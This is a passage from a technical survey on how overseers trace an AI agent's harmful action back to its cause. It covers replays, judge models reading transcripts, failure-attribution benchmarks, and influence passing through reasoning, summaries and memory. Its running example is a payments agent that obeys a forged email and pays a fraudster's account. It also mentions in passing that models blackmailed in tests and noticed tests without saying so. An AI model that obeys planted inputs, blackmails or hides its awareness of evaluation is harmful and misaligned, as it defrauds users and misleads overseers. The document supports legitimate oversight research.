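and two outcomes that depend on the same luck have a positive covariance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this idea to training language-model agents. An overseer could likewise give each forged-email replay and its genuine-email partner the same sequence of tool failures. The benefit would shrink once the two agents started calling different tools.

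Credit estimates also depend on how the model is restarted. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, changed single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. Two identical passes, both resumed from the model's saved internal state, disagreed on 9% to 23% of the credit estimates. Feeding the recorded text back in as a new prompt, as most replay methods do, raised that share by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. Matteson recommends that every study report how often identical replays disagree.

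### A judge and a hindsight score

Zhang tested two of the scores from the previous section, the judge's score and a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO. The judge in this test was a 72-billion-parameter model. Within each run, Zhang computed the rank correlation between each score and the measured effects.

The median was 0.11 for the judge (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17) and 0.02 for hindsight credit (−0.11 to 0.08). The judge's result is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. It may also reflect something simpler than identifying causes, such as a tendency to rate certain kinds of action higher.

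These low figures don't show that the scores are bad, because they come from earlier reruns with only three continuations per action. On the 172 turns that Zhang later remeasured with 16 continuations, the new order correlated at just 0.06 with the old one. Even a perfect score would probably have looked poor when compared with the earlier reruns.

With 16 continuations, the median rank correlation was 0.78 for the judge (interval 0 to 0.78) and 0.20 for hindsight credit (interval −0.32 to 0.60). Of the 43 runs, Zhang could compute the correlation in only 13 for the judge and 23 for hindsight credit, because it requires some variation in both the scores and the effects. The judge may be fairly good at ordering turns in runs where the turns clearly differ, but 13 runs are too few to establish that.

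### When the text is the whole state

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues worked under much better conditions. Their teams of agents solve mathematics problems by passing messages, and each agent reads only the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions. The record is then the complete state, in the sense that for any message a,

P(what follows | a, recorded text) = P(what follows | a, complete state)

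An overseer can rerun such a team exactly, apart from sampling noise, because there are no mailboxes or running programs to restore.

Even here, a trained critic ranked the messages much less accurately than four fresh reruns of each message did (0.29 versus 0.69). Training the critic on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap.

Chen and colleagues also measured the error from assigning credit by deleting a message. At 150 points in a three-agent team, they compared the result without the first agent's message to the average result over the messages that agent might have written. The two differed by about 0.16 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of that is sampling noise because each average comes from only a few reruns. As the previous section explained, the error from deletion distorts comparisons between different points in a run, and tracing a cause requires those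 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues' 0.69 is not directly comparable with Zhang's 0.33. Zhang ranked different turns, whereas Chen and colleagues ranked four versions of the same message and left out points where every version scored the same. In their two-agent team, the first agent writes a plan that the second immediately follows, so changing the message has a good chance of changing the answer.

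Agreement was much lower in other teams. Chen and colleagues ran four continuations from each version of the team's first message, split them into halves, and checked whether the halves ranked the versions alike. If S is the variance of the versions' true values and N is the sampling variance of a four-run average, each half has a noise variance of 2N, and the expected agreement is S / (S + 2N).

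| Team | S | N | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one message each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two messages each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Chain of three | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chain of five | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

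Agreement declines mainly because the first message often matters less. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording has almost no effect on the answer. By the same formula, ranking versions of that message as reliably as in the two-agent team would take roughly 110 continuations of each version instead of two. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since four messages between two agents gave better agreement than three in a chain.

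Moghaddasi's wildfire study supports the result on learned critics. Four critics explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return, but they gave individual actions 9 to 42 times as much credit as reruns measured. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training.

A critic is given the outcome of only the action the agent took, but credit depends on the outcomes of all 20 actions it could have taken. This is another reason a model that predicts fraud accurately can be wrong about which email changed the outcome.

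### Choosing a step at random

Zhang's other experiment tested whether the scores help repair a failed run. For each of 30 failures, Zhang used a score to pick one of four turns. Zhang then chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often at that turn in the first set of reruns, and used the second set to measure how well it worked.

| How the turn was chosen | Success after the original action | Success after the chosen alternative | Gain in percentage points |
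|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hindsight credit | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 |

The hindsight score's gain of 8.5 points has an interval of 0.6 to 20.6, so changing the action at that turn probably helped. But the score determined only the turn, while the earlier reruns determined the action. Testing the score itself requires a comparison with a random turn, using the same rule for choosing actions. Success was 3.3 points higher at the score's turn than at the random turn (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and 3.5 points higher at the judge's turn (0 to 9.0).

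Zhang's breakdown of the 8.5-point gain shows why the first comparison is misleading. Replacing the action at an average turn gained 3.8 points. Another 2.4 came from a lower baseline, because the original action did unusually badly when repeated at the turns the score selected. Only 2.3 points came from the replacement action doing better at the selected turn than at an average one.

The same thing can happen in the payments run. Suppose a score picks the forged email, and replacing it with a genuine one cuts the chance of fraud by 0.60. In the earlier figures, replacing the vendor file with a genuine one cuts it by 0.74, and changing the calendar output has no effect. Replacing one of these three observations at random would therefore cut it by 0.45 on average, so the score's choice is only 0.15 better than a random one.

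The scores may still be useful for choosing a turn. Zhang estimates that a test with 30 failures would detect a true 5-point advantage for hindsight credit only about 45% of the time, compared with 91% for a test with 80 failures. But the repairs worked about as well when Zhang removed the information about how the run ended, which is what makes the score a hindsight score. In a fresh test that allowed nearly any turn, the success rate was 6.5% with that information and 7.3% without it.

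Other studies also suggest that the choice of step matters less than it seems. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) restarted failed runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. Restarting just before the error worked better than starting the whole task again, but so did restarting from a random earlier step. Doing better than a full restart therefore doesn't show that anyone found the error.

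*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in training, without using reruns as a reference. Customer-service agents scored 0.510 on new tasks when credit was concentrated on the turns where the database moved towards the correct result, 0.513 when the same credit went to random turns, and 0.563 when every turn received equal credit. Targeting the turns where progress occurred therefore had no detectable benefit over choosing turns at random.

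In 98% of runs, all the visible progress came in a single turn, when the agent wrote to the database. But success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, including lookups that supplied the order and product numbers. In the payments run, a score based on visible progress would credit the transfer and nothing the agent had read beforehand.

These results are compatible with the success of reruns in training. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* raised a coding agent's success rate to 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training of the same duration, although it used only one rerun at each selected step. Training covered 24,000 runs, so errors in individual credits could largely average out. An overseer usually has only one harmful run to explain, so the errors can't average out across runs.

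### What this means for harmful actions

These experiments measured success at household chores, mathematics, firefighting and similar tasks, and they changed agents' actions or their messages to each other. None of them traced a harmful action to an outside observation. An overseer can still use the same tests by measuring the chance of harm instead of the success rate.

Effects may be easier to measure in that setting, because a planted instruction or forged email can change the chance of harm far more than a typical household action changes the chance of success, and reruns measure large effects well. Comparing scores with a random choice should also be more informative in a long trajectory. Zhang's random picks, made from only four turns, matched the hindsight score's picks on 8 of the 30 failures. In a history of 300 components with one or two real causes, a random pick would almost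 always be irrelevant, so a good score would be easy to distinguish from chance.

A better test would take unsafe runs from a simulation such as AgentDojo, replace the highest-scoring observation with an ordinary one, and compare the reruns with placebo replays. Other reruns could replace a random observation, or the one just before the action, to show whether choosing by score works better than these simple rules.

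The test also has to check that the agent still completes the user's legitimate task. Otherwise a score that always ranks the user's request highest could do well, because removing a request to pay an invoice also stops the agent from paying the forger.

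## Can a model find the cause by reading the transcript?

An overseer who can't rerun the agent or compute its probabilities can still give the transcript to another language model and ask what went wrong. In most tests of this approach, the model has to find the step where an agent made the decisive mistake in a failed task. These tests show how well a model can trace an outcome back through a long record, although finding a mistake is different from finding the observation that led to a harmful action.

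### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues began this line of research in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People had marked the decisive error in each run, and a model had to find it with one of three procedures:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred.
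- Binary search: the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then halves that part again, until one step remains.

The best of them named the exact step only about 14% of the time.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried the same procedures with three recent models. Binary search was now right 31.5% to 37.5% of the time, and all-at-once 14.7% to 17.9%. Counting answers one step away as correct raises the all-at-once figure to about 46%. So in roughly three runs out of ten the model was off by exactly one step, which looks more like miscounting or a disagreement about where an error begins than a failure to follow the run. Such a miss would matter little to an overseer, who would read the neighbouring steps anyway.

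Some of the runs are also poor test cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 45% of the failures by hand-built teams, the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A label that names one agent's mistake can't describe such a failure.

### Injected errors and fuller logs

Causing failures on purpose is one way to get more reliable labels. *Who&When Pro* describes 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark keeps only the injections that turned a success into a failure.

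These errors are much easier to find. On 300 of the text-only runs, Deng and colleagues' three models were correct about 70% of the time with all-at-once reading. But runs in the full benchmark average only 7.5 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and some have more than one accepted answer. An inserted error may also stand out from the steps around it. The 70% is therefore weak evidence of how well models find natural mistakes in long runs.

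Another problem with Who&When is that its logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they were given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes every agent's full input for 220 failures. When they hid the inputs, accuracy fell from 28% to 18% for all-at-once reading and from 30% to 19% for a model that could search the record.

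Missing inputs are even worse for someone looking for an observation. An outputs-only log of the payments run would contain the plan (c4), the reasoning (c7) and the transfer (c8), but not the forged email or the vendor file.

Chen and colleagues also let the searching model check its guesses by rerunning the system from steps it suspected. A rerun helps only if the model picks the right step to test. Adding reruns raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers out of 220.

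### Following the dependencies

A mistake early in a run can make many later steps look wrong, although they only repeat it. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to separate the source of an error from the steps that carry it forward. Their method has four stages:

1. A model works out how the task should have gone from the instructions, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer. It doesn't see the intermediate steps, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't mislead it.
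2. It summarises the run in short windows and picks out suspicious steps.
3. It labels the relation between each pair of suspicious steps. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or have nothing to do with it, and some steps lead nowhere.
4. It keeps the three strongest candidates, asks whether correcting each one would have produced the right outcome, and re-examines the steps around its choice.

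In the payments run, the transfer (c8) builds on the agent's reasoning (c7), so the search for the cause moves back from c8 to c7. The transfer does not depend on the calendar check, so the check is no longer a possible cause.

The fourth stage resembles a replay but doesn't run any agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that models that judge transcripts reason about what would have happened without executing it. With its best settings, FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of Who&When's automatically generated runs and 29.1% of its hand-built ones.

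DeFA also draws links between steps. Some are based on the format of the messages, such as a tool request and its result, and others on their content, such as a retrieved number that reappears in a calculation. The model then traces how each suspicious event contributed to the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film earnings at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, matching the human label.

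DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all Who&When runs, well ahead of the other methods tested. Much of its lead over all-at-once reading disappears if answers within three steps of the correct one also count. DeFA then scores 69% to 72% and all-at-once reading 61% to 73%, with all-at-once reading ahead on one of the three models.

The links may be more useful to an overseer than the final verdict. In the film example the agent misread a correct source, but in the payments run it correctly read sources that were false. Both methods look for an agent's mistake, so they would probably stop at c4 or c7. The links from c7 back to the email and the vendor file would show which observations to test, but not that either one changed the agent's behaviour.

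### Runs of 145 steps

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with a median length of 145 steps. Typically, 48 more steps follow the decisive error. In one example, an agent planning a trip treated the price of one night's lodging as the price of two. Later checks corrected the budget for food and activities but left the lodging error in place.

Five existing methods were tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Who&When, these methods found the exact step 30% to 36% of the time, but on the new benchmark the best reached 13.2%. FALAT scored lowest on the new benchmark at 2.8%, below all-at-once reading at 7.6%. FALAT needs a stronger model. On a 200-run subset, it scored 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0% with Kimi K3.

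The researchers' own method raised accuracy on the full benchmark to 24.1%. It divides the run into segments, summarises each one and uses the summaries to pick out candidate steps. It then rereads the original text of those steps, along with the earlier instruction the agent was following if the log has one. Finally, it checks whether the error was already in that instruction or arose while the agent carried it out. With stronger models, the method reached about 30% on the subset. Removing any one part lowered accuracy on the subset, but none of the drops was statistically significant, so we don't know which parts help.

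Human readers also disagree about such runs. When two of the benchmark's annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the final labels should be better than one person's opinion. Even so, the 24.1% result looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40.3% agreement than with a perfect score.

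Some of the difficulty arises because papers define the cause differently. LongRCA labels the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, whereas TraceElephant labels the point where failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check it, lets it through, TraceElephant labels the checker's step. In the payments run, LongRCA's rule would probably select the plan that left out a phone call (c4), while TraceElephant's would probably select the reasoning that accepted the account (c7). A model that understood the run perfectly could still give an answer that is wrong under one of these definitions.

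### Right answers without reading

A model's accuracy can also look better than it is if the labelled step tends to be in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. On three of their five sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. (On the other two it was right 15% and 41% of the time.)

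This is because most of these agents gave up, often by handing the customer to a human, without having done anything harmful. No step in such a run made failure unavoidable, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for real decisive steps by cutting off each failed run after every step and testing whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the right database. A run has a decisive step if the answer changes from yes to no, which happened in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, they also tested rules that pick a step by its position. The best rule was right 44% of the time, while random guessing was right 43% of the time because the runs were so short.

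The share of failures with a verifiable step was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for shop tasks in the main test, 8% for a coding agent, and 87% for a telephone-company support agent. Harmful actions are more likely to have such a step because they change something the agent can't undo. In the payments run, though, the test would select the transfer itself, because the agent could still have paid the right account until then. The overseer already knows that the loss became irreversible at the transfer.

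One of their tests shows how much a low score can depend on the label's definition. A language model read the airline runs and found 41% of the labelled steps in one set and 5% in another. After they told it that the label marks the point of giving up, it found 85% and 31%.

### Which published results survive

Naagarajan and Streif's correction compares each method with the best rule that ignores the content of the run:

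Lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each rule always picks the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. The rule is selected on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't chosen to fit the test data, and the scores are averaged over many such splits. A method gets credit only if its lift is clearly above zero after allowing for the number of methods tested.

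Only the accuracies were available for ten published Who&When results, so the runs were resampled and the best rule was recalculated each time. A result passed if the 95% interval for its lift was entirely above zero. The table includes three later systems, RAFFLES, CORRECT and AgenTracer. Zhang and colleagues trained AgenTracer on replay labels.

| Method | Automatically generated runs (126) | Hand-built runs (58) |
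|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best original Who&When result | 25.4%, does not survive | 8.6%, does not survive |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, survives | 17.2%, does not survive |
| AgenTracer, without the right answer | 37.3%, survives | 20.7%, does not survive |
| AgenTracer, with the right answer | 42.9%, survives | not listed |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, survives | 27.6%, survives |
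| A method based on causal graphs | not listed | 29.3%, survives |

Six of the ten results survive, so models gain something by reading the transcript. The evidence is weaker for the hand-built runs, which are longer and so more like the runs an overseer would investigate. The two surviving results for those runs are 16 and 17 correct answers out of 58, and both intervals start only two percentage points above zero.

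FALAT and DeFA were not in this comparison. FALAT's 46.0% on the automatic runs is far above the position rule, but its 29.1% on the hand-built ones is borderline, like the other two. DeFA's results combine both kinds of run. Even the better rule for each kind would score only 14.7% on that combination, so DeFA's 48.9% to 52.7% can't come from these simple rules.

A slightly better rule, always naming the second step, is right in 26.0% of the automatic runs, just above the best original result.

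### Scoring a diagnosis by its consequences

*ReplayRCA*, published in October 2026, does without labels. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they calculate refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A second model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why, and chooses one step and one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is

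Causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The reading model can't send the agent advice, because the benchmark discards or shortens any free text in the replacement.

The 62 failures range from 33 to 152 steps and average 66. All are stable, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five unchanged replays from its first irreversible action. Requiring stability makes the effect of a repair easier to measure, but it excludes rare accidents, such as a payments assistant that obeys a forged email in 2% of runs.

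Thirteen models took the test, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4. Some of the results are:

| Diagnosis | Causal repair, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, the highest score | 51.3 | 40 to 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 35 to 55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, forced to change the last step | 28.1 | 17 to 39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest score | 32.3 | 22 to 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with maximum reasoning effort | 47.4 | 37 to 58 |
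| Original action at a random step | −0.6 | −2 to 0 |

None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable evidence of which models are better. The four Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort in the main comparison, which lowered Haiku's score by 15 points. Five failures were too hard for all 13 models, possibly because the agent had made several independent mistakes that one action couldn't fix.

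The placebo, which repeated the agent's original action at a random step, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a diagnosis that changed nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

GPT-6.1 Sol's gain was 17 points smaller when it was forced to change the last step, so the rule that did so well on Naagarajan and Streif's labels hurts performance here. The remaining gain of 28 points is still substantial. A model that understands the task can often add a missing email or correct a refund at the end, wherever the problem began.

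Consistency is a bigger concern for an overseer who has only a single run to explain. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its average score hardly changed, but it chose the same step in only 74% of them. The measured repair for a single failure differed by an average of 21 points between the two attempts. Noise from using only five continuations explains part of that difference, but it doesn't explain the changes of step.

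In a second test, models watched the same failures as they unfolded, mixed with successful runs, and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the failures fell from 45.2 points when reading finished runs to 30.6 when watching them live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The difference was not significant for the three other models that took both tests.

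### Why a successful repair need not identify the cause

Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 repairs the run, and so does correcting the amount at step 40. *ReplayRCA* accepts both, on the grounds that an operator mainly wants a correction that works.

In one of its runs, an agent was handling late deliveries. Its email to a customer was missing or incomplete, and the run failed at step 44. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two others made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which worked three times out of five, compared with none under the placebo. A twelfth model also chose step 34 but had the agent look up a different order, which worked only once. The last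 model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent never succeeded, compared with three successes under the placebo.

The score therefore combines two abilities, identifying what went wrong and knowing what to do instead. A model that works out the correct refund itself can insert it at the end without knowing why the agent got it wrong. Agreeing with other models about the step is also a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth, but it would have ranked first if the score had been how often a model chose the step most of the others chose.

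The gap is even wider in the payments run. Replacing the transfer with a payment to the genuine account would be a perfect repair at c8, but the overseer would learn nothing from it about the forged email. Like the repair methods described earlier, the reading model can replace only the agent's actions, so it can't give the email as an answer. To find the source, an overseer would have to ask the model for an observation to replace instead.

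### Is the agent's own explanation better evidence?

The overseer could also ask the agent why it made the transfer. Unlike an outside reader, the same model given the same history can recompute the activations it had when it acted. But its answer is still newly generated text, and the history it draws on includes its earlier reasoning. The payments assistant would probably say that the email and the vendor file agreed, but it could get that answer by reading c7, as any other model could.

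Two results described earlier give reason to doubt that a model can find the cause this way. Remarks about self-preservation barely affected models' blackmail, and Claude Opus 4.6 noticed some tests without saying so. But neither result came from asking an agent which input had changed its decision, so they don't show how often its answer would be wrong.

Replays could test whether an agent can identify the cause of its own action better than another model can. Researchers would first use them to measure the effect of each observation in a simulated run. They would then ask the agent, in a separate copy of the finished run, which observation had mattered most, and ask an unrelated model the same question about the same transcript. The runs should include suspicious messages that had no effect and dull ones that had a large effect, because a reader who guesses from appearances will get both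 wrong. If the agent does no better than the unrelated model, its explanation is no more informative than another model's reading of the transcript.

The question also has to specify the alternative, because "the email made me pay" is true compared with receiving a genuine email but nearly false compared with receiving no email. A vague answer can still help, since an agent that mentions both the email and the vendor file gives the overseer two good candidate causes to test.

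## What if the influence passed through the agent's own reasoning, notes or memory?

An agent often copies what it reads into its own text and later acts on the copy. Take a simpler payments run, without the vendor file (c6) or the reasoning that compared it with the email (c7). The forged email (c3) leads the agent to write the false account number into its plan (c4), and the agent then pays. The figures are again invented:

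| Email (c3) | Plan (c4) | Chance of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| as recorded | as recorded | 0.95 |
| deleted | as recorded | 0.93 |
| deleted | written afresh | 0.03 |

Deleting the email gives a leave-one-out score of log(0.95 / 0.93) = 0.02, so the email looks harmless. But if the agent always copies the number into its plan, the email's total effect is 92 percentage points. Nearly all of that influence goes through the plan, which the deletion leaves in place.

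### Tracing backwards

The overseer can follow the influence back one link at a time:

1. Find the earlier component that the transfer depended on, here the plan.
2. Make the plan the new target and score only what came before it.
3. Repeat until the search reaches something that came from outside the agent, here the email.

The second step works because it measures the email's effect on the plan itself, so the plan can no longer mask that effect. Suppose the agent writes the forged number into its plan 96% of the time after reading the email. Without the email, it would be very unlikely to guess the number, so the email's score for the plan is very large.

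The first step can miss components that matter. If the overseer deletes the plan but leaves the email, the agent can take the number from the email again, and the chance of the transfer might fall only to 0.90. The plan then scores 0.05 and the email 0.02, so an irrelevant component could easily outrank both. Deleting the plan and the email together would show that they matter.

*Tokengeist* (2026) automates backward tracing for conversations, using attention as the score. When the search reaches an assistant turn, it runs the attribution again on the text before that turn. Repeating the attribution this way beat a single pass with the same scoring method in all four replays where the scored model had generated the conversation itself. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens, tracing influence from the prompt through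 the generated text to the output.

Scoring every link separately would be slow. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one unit of text and record, in the same pass, how the log-probability of every later unit changes. A run with 300 components needs about 300 passes to score all 44,850 pairs. In the payments run, deleting the email would make the plan far less likely but hardly change the probability of the transfer. They tested the method on the written reasoning of four models, not on agents with tools.

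Each link also adds a chance of error. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark of unsafe actions, leave-one-out correctly identified 85% of the causes immediately before the action and 37% of the earlier ones. If it were 85% accurate on every link and the errors were independent, a two-link trace would be right 72% of the time and a six-link trace 38%, hardly better than the 37% from a single round of deletions.

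Errors in estimating the effect of each link also multiply. If the email put the forged number into the plan in only 80% of runs, and the plan were the only route to the transfer, the email's total effect would be 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74. An overseer who underestimates each of three links by 10% underestimates the whole effect by 27%. Replaying from before the email avoids this because it measures the whole chain at once. Backward tracing is therefore most useful for deciding where to start the replay.

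### Acting on reasoning written for another history

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) tested how strongly an agent follows its own reasoning when the record contradicts it, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. From time to time, a background process locked or unlocked a file and announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

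The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning within each pair. The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | the same history | 0 | 0 |
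| File locked | the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | the same history | 45 | 41 |

Changing the history while holding the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs. An overseer who changed the original observation but kept the reasoning would therefore have concluded that the observation made almost no difference.

Correcting only the false fact in the agent's reasoning isn't enough to undo that fact's influence. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited just the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in only one pair. The agent seems to follow the conclusion and plan in its reasoning more than the stated fact. In the payments run, the overseer should therefore let the agent rewrite the whole plan instead of replacing the account number in it.

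When the lock had changed during the run, the result was less consistent across models. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own.

An agent can also keep relying on an old note after seeing a correction. In another test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an announcement then showed that the file had since been locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. Fresh reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases. A payments agent might likewise keep using a forged account number from its notes after reading a message that corrects it.

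### Resampling the reasoning

Deletion asks how the recorded action fits a history with a gap in it. Resampling puts something else in the gap and lets the model carry on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for each sentence S in a model's reasoning:

1. Keep everything before S, let the model write a new sentence T and finish its answer, and repeat this 100 times.
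2. Do the same with S kept in place.
3. Discard the runs in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The importance of S is

Importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. We can also use the same reruns to measure how S affects a later sentence, by comparing how often a sentence with that meaning appears with and without S.

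The study used 20 reasoning traces from ten mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences each. Interrupting the model and forcing an immediate answer made calculations appear most important. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. The results can differ because a calculation can supply the answer even when the plan had already made that calculation almost certain.

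Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by blocking later text from attending to each sentence. The rank correlation between these results and those from resampling averaged only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Sampling noise explains part of the difference, but direct and total effects should also differ more when more text separates two sentences.

Step 3 is hard to apply to the payments run because, if 96% of new plans repeat the forged number, only about four of 100 reruns contain a different plan. To handle ideas that recur like this, Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stops recurring, which they call its resilience. They then measure its effect using only runs in which it never recurs. In their blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important under ordinary resampling, but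 planning sentences stood out under this stricter test.

An overseer can also use resilience to decide where to look next. If the forged number returns every time the agent rewrites its plan, the source is probably still in the history before the plan. Resampling the plan can't identify that source, so the overseer has to replace the email as well.

If an outcome becomes more likely after a particular sentence, that doesn't prove the agent needed the sentence, since it might have reached the same outcome another way. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares partly finished reasoning with a fresh start that has the same total computing budget. Only one of 178 cases showed value in the partial reasoning that a fresh start could not reproduce. Those cases concern problem-solving success, but the control is just as useful for fraud. If fresh runs without the email often reach the same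 plan, the email does not explain the plan.

### When a summary replaces the history

A long run eventually exceeds the amount of text that a model can read at once. Many agents then compress their context by replacing older messages with a summary written by a language model. If a summary that says "vendor's account confirmed" and gives the forged number has replaced the email, a deletion score can't test the email because it is no longer in the visible history.

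Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how such summaries affect an agent's next steps. At 590 compression points in AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps, they let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the latest events in full or a new summary of them. Across 4,640 continuations, blocked or failed actions were 10.8 percentage points more common at the first step when the agent had the summary. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls.

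In a separate test, they sampled the agent's next action 24 times under each version of the history and measured how far its behaviour differed from its behaviour with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the latest events were kept in full after an older summary, 0.233 when a new summary covered them, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarising the latest events removed roughly 60% of their influence.

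Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the researchers rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded steps but did not check whether the rebuilt states matched the originals. Some of the measured difference could therefore come from errors in rebuilding the states.

A follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran the agent to the end of the task nine times with and nine times without each of 197 compressions. Only 11 compressions lowered the success rate by more than 0.5. In the 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compressions made no difference to the success rate, while 27 of the 130 in successful runs lowered it. Losing one success in nine counted as a drop, so some of the smaller drops are probably chance. These results suggest that a bad outcome following a summary isn't enough reason for an overseer to blame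 the summary.

The same experiment works for a harmful action. The overseer continues the run twice from just before the compression, once with the full history and once with the summary, and counts the transfers in each. To find the source of a false statement in the summary, they can ask the summarising model to write the summary again from a history with a genuine email. This is possible only if the operator saved the text that the summary replaced.

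A summary can also cause harm by leaving something out. Suppose the user had told the agent to phone before paying any new account, and the summary dropped this instruction. Ranking the components still in the history can't find the missing instruction, but the comparison before and after compression can reveal the effect of omitting it.

### Memories that act in a later session

Many agents save notes to a memory store and retrieve them days later. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied two ways an assistant's mistake can survive in a long conversation. The assistant may save it to memory, or the user may ask a follow-up question that assumes it is correct. They planted an error at turn 3 of 15-turn dialogues and compared four versions, in which the error passed through memory only, the user's next question only, both, or neither.

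In tests of two 7-billion-parameter models with simulated users, introducing the error raised the share of ordinary replies that contained it by 58 and 64 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 and 7 points after twelve turns. The error lasted longer in memory, and the models could still repeat it when asked directly about the fact. An agent that no longer mentions a false detail may therefore still act on it when a later task calls for it.

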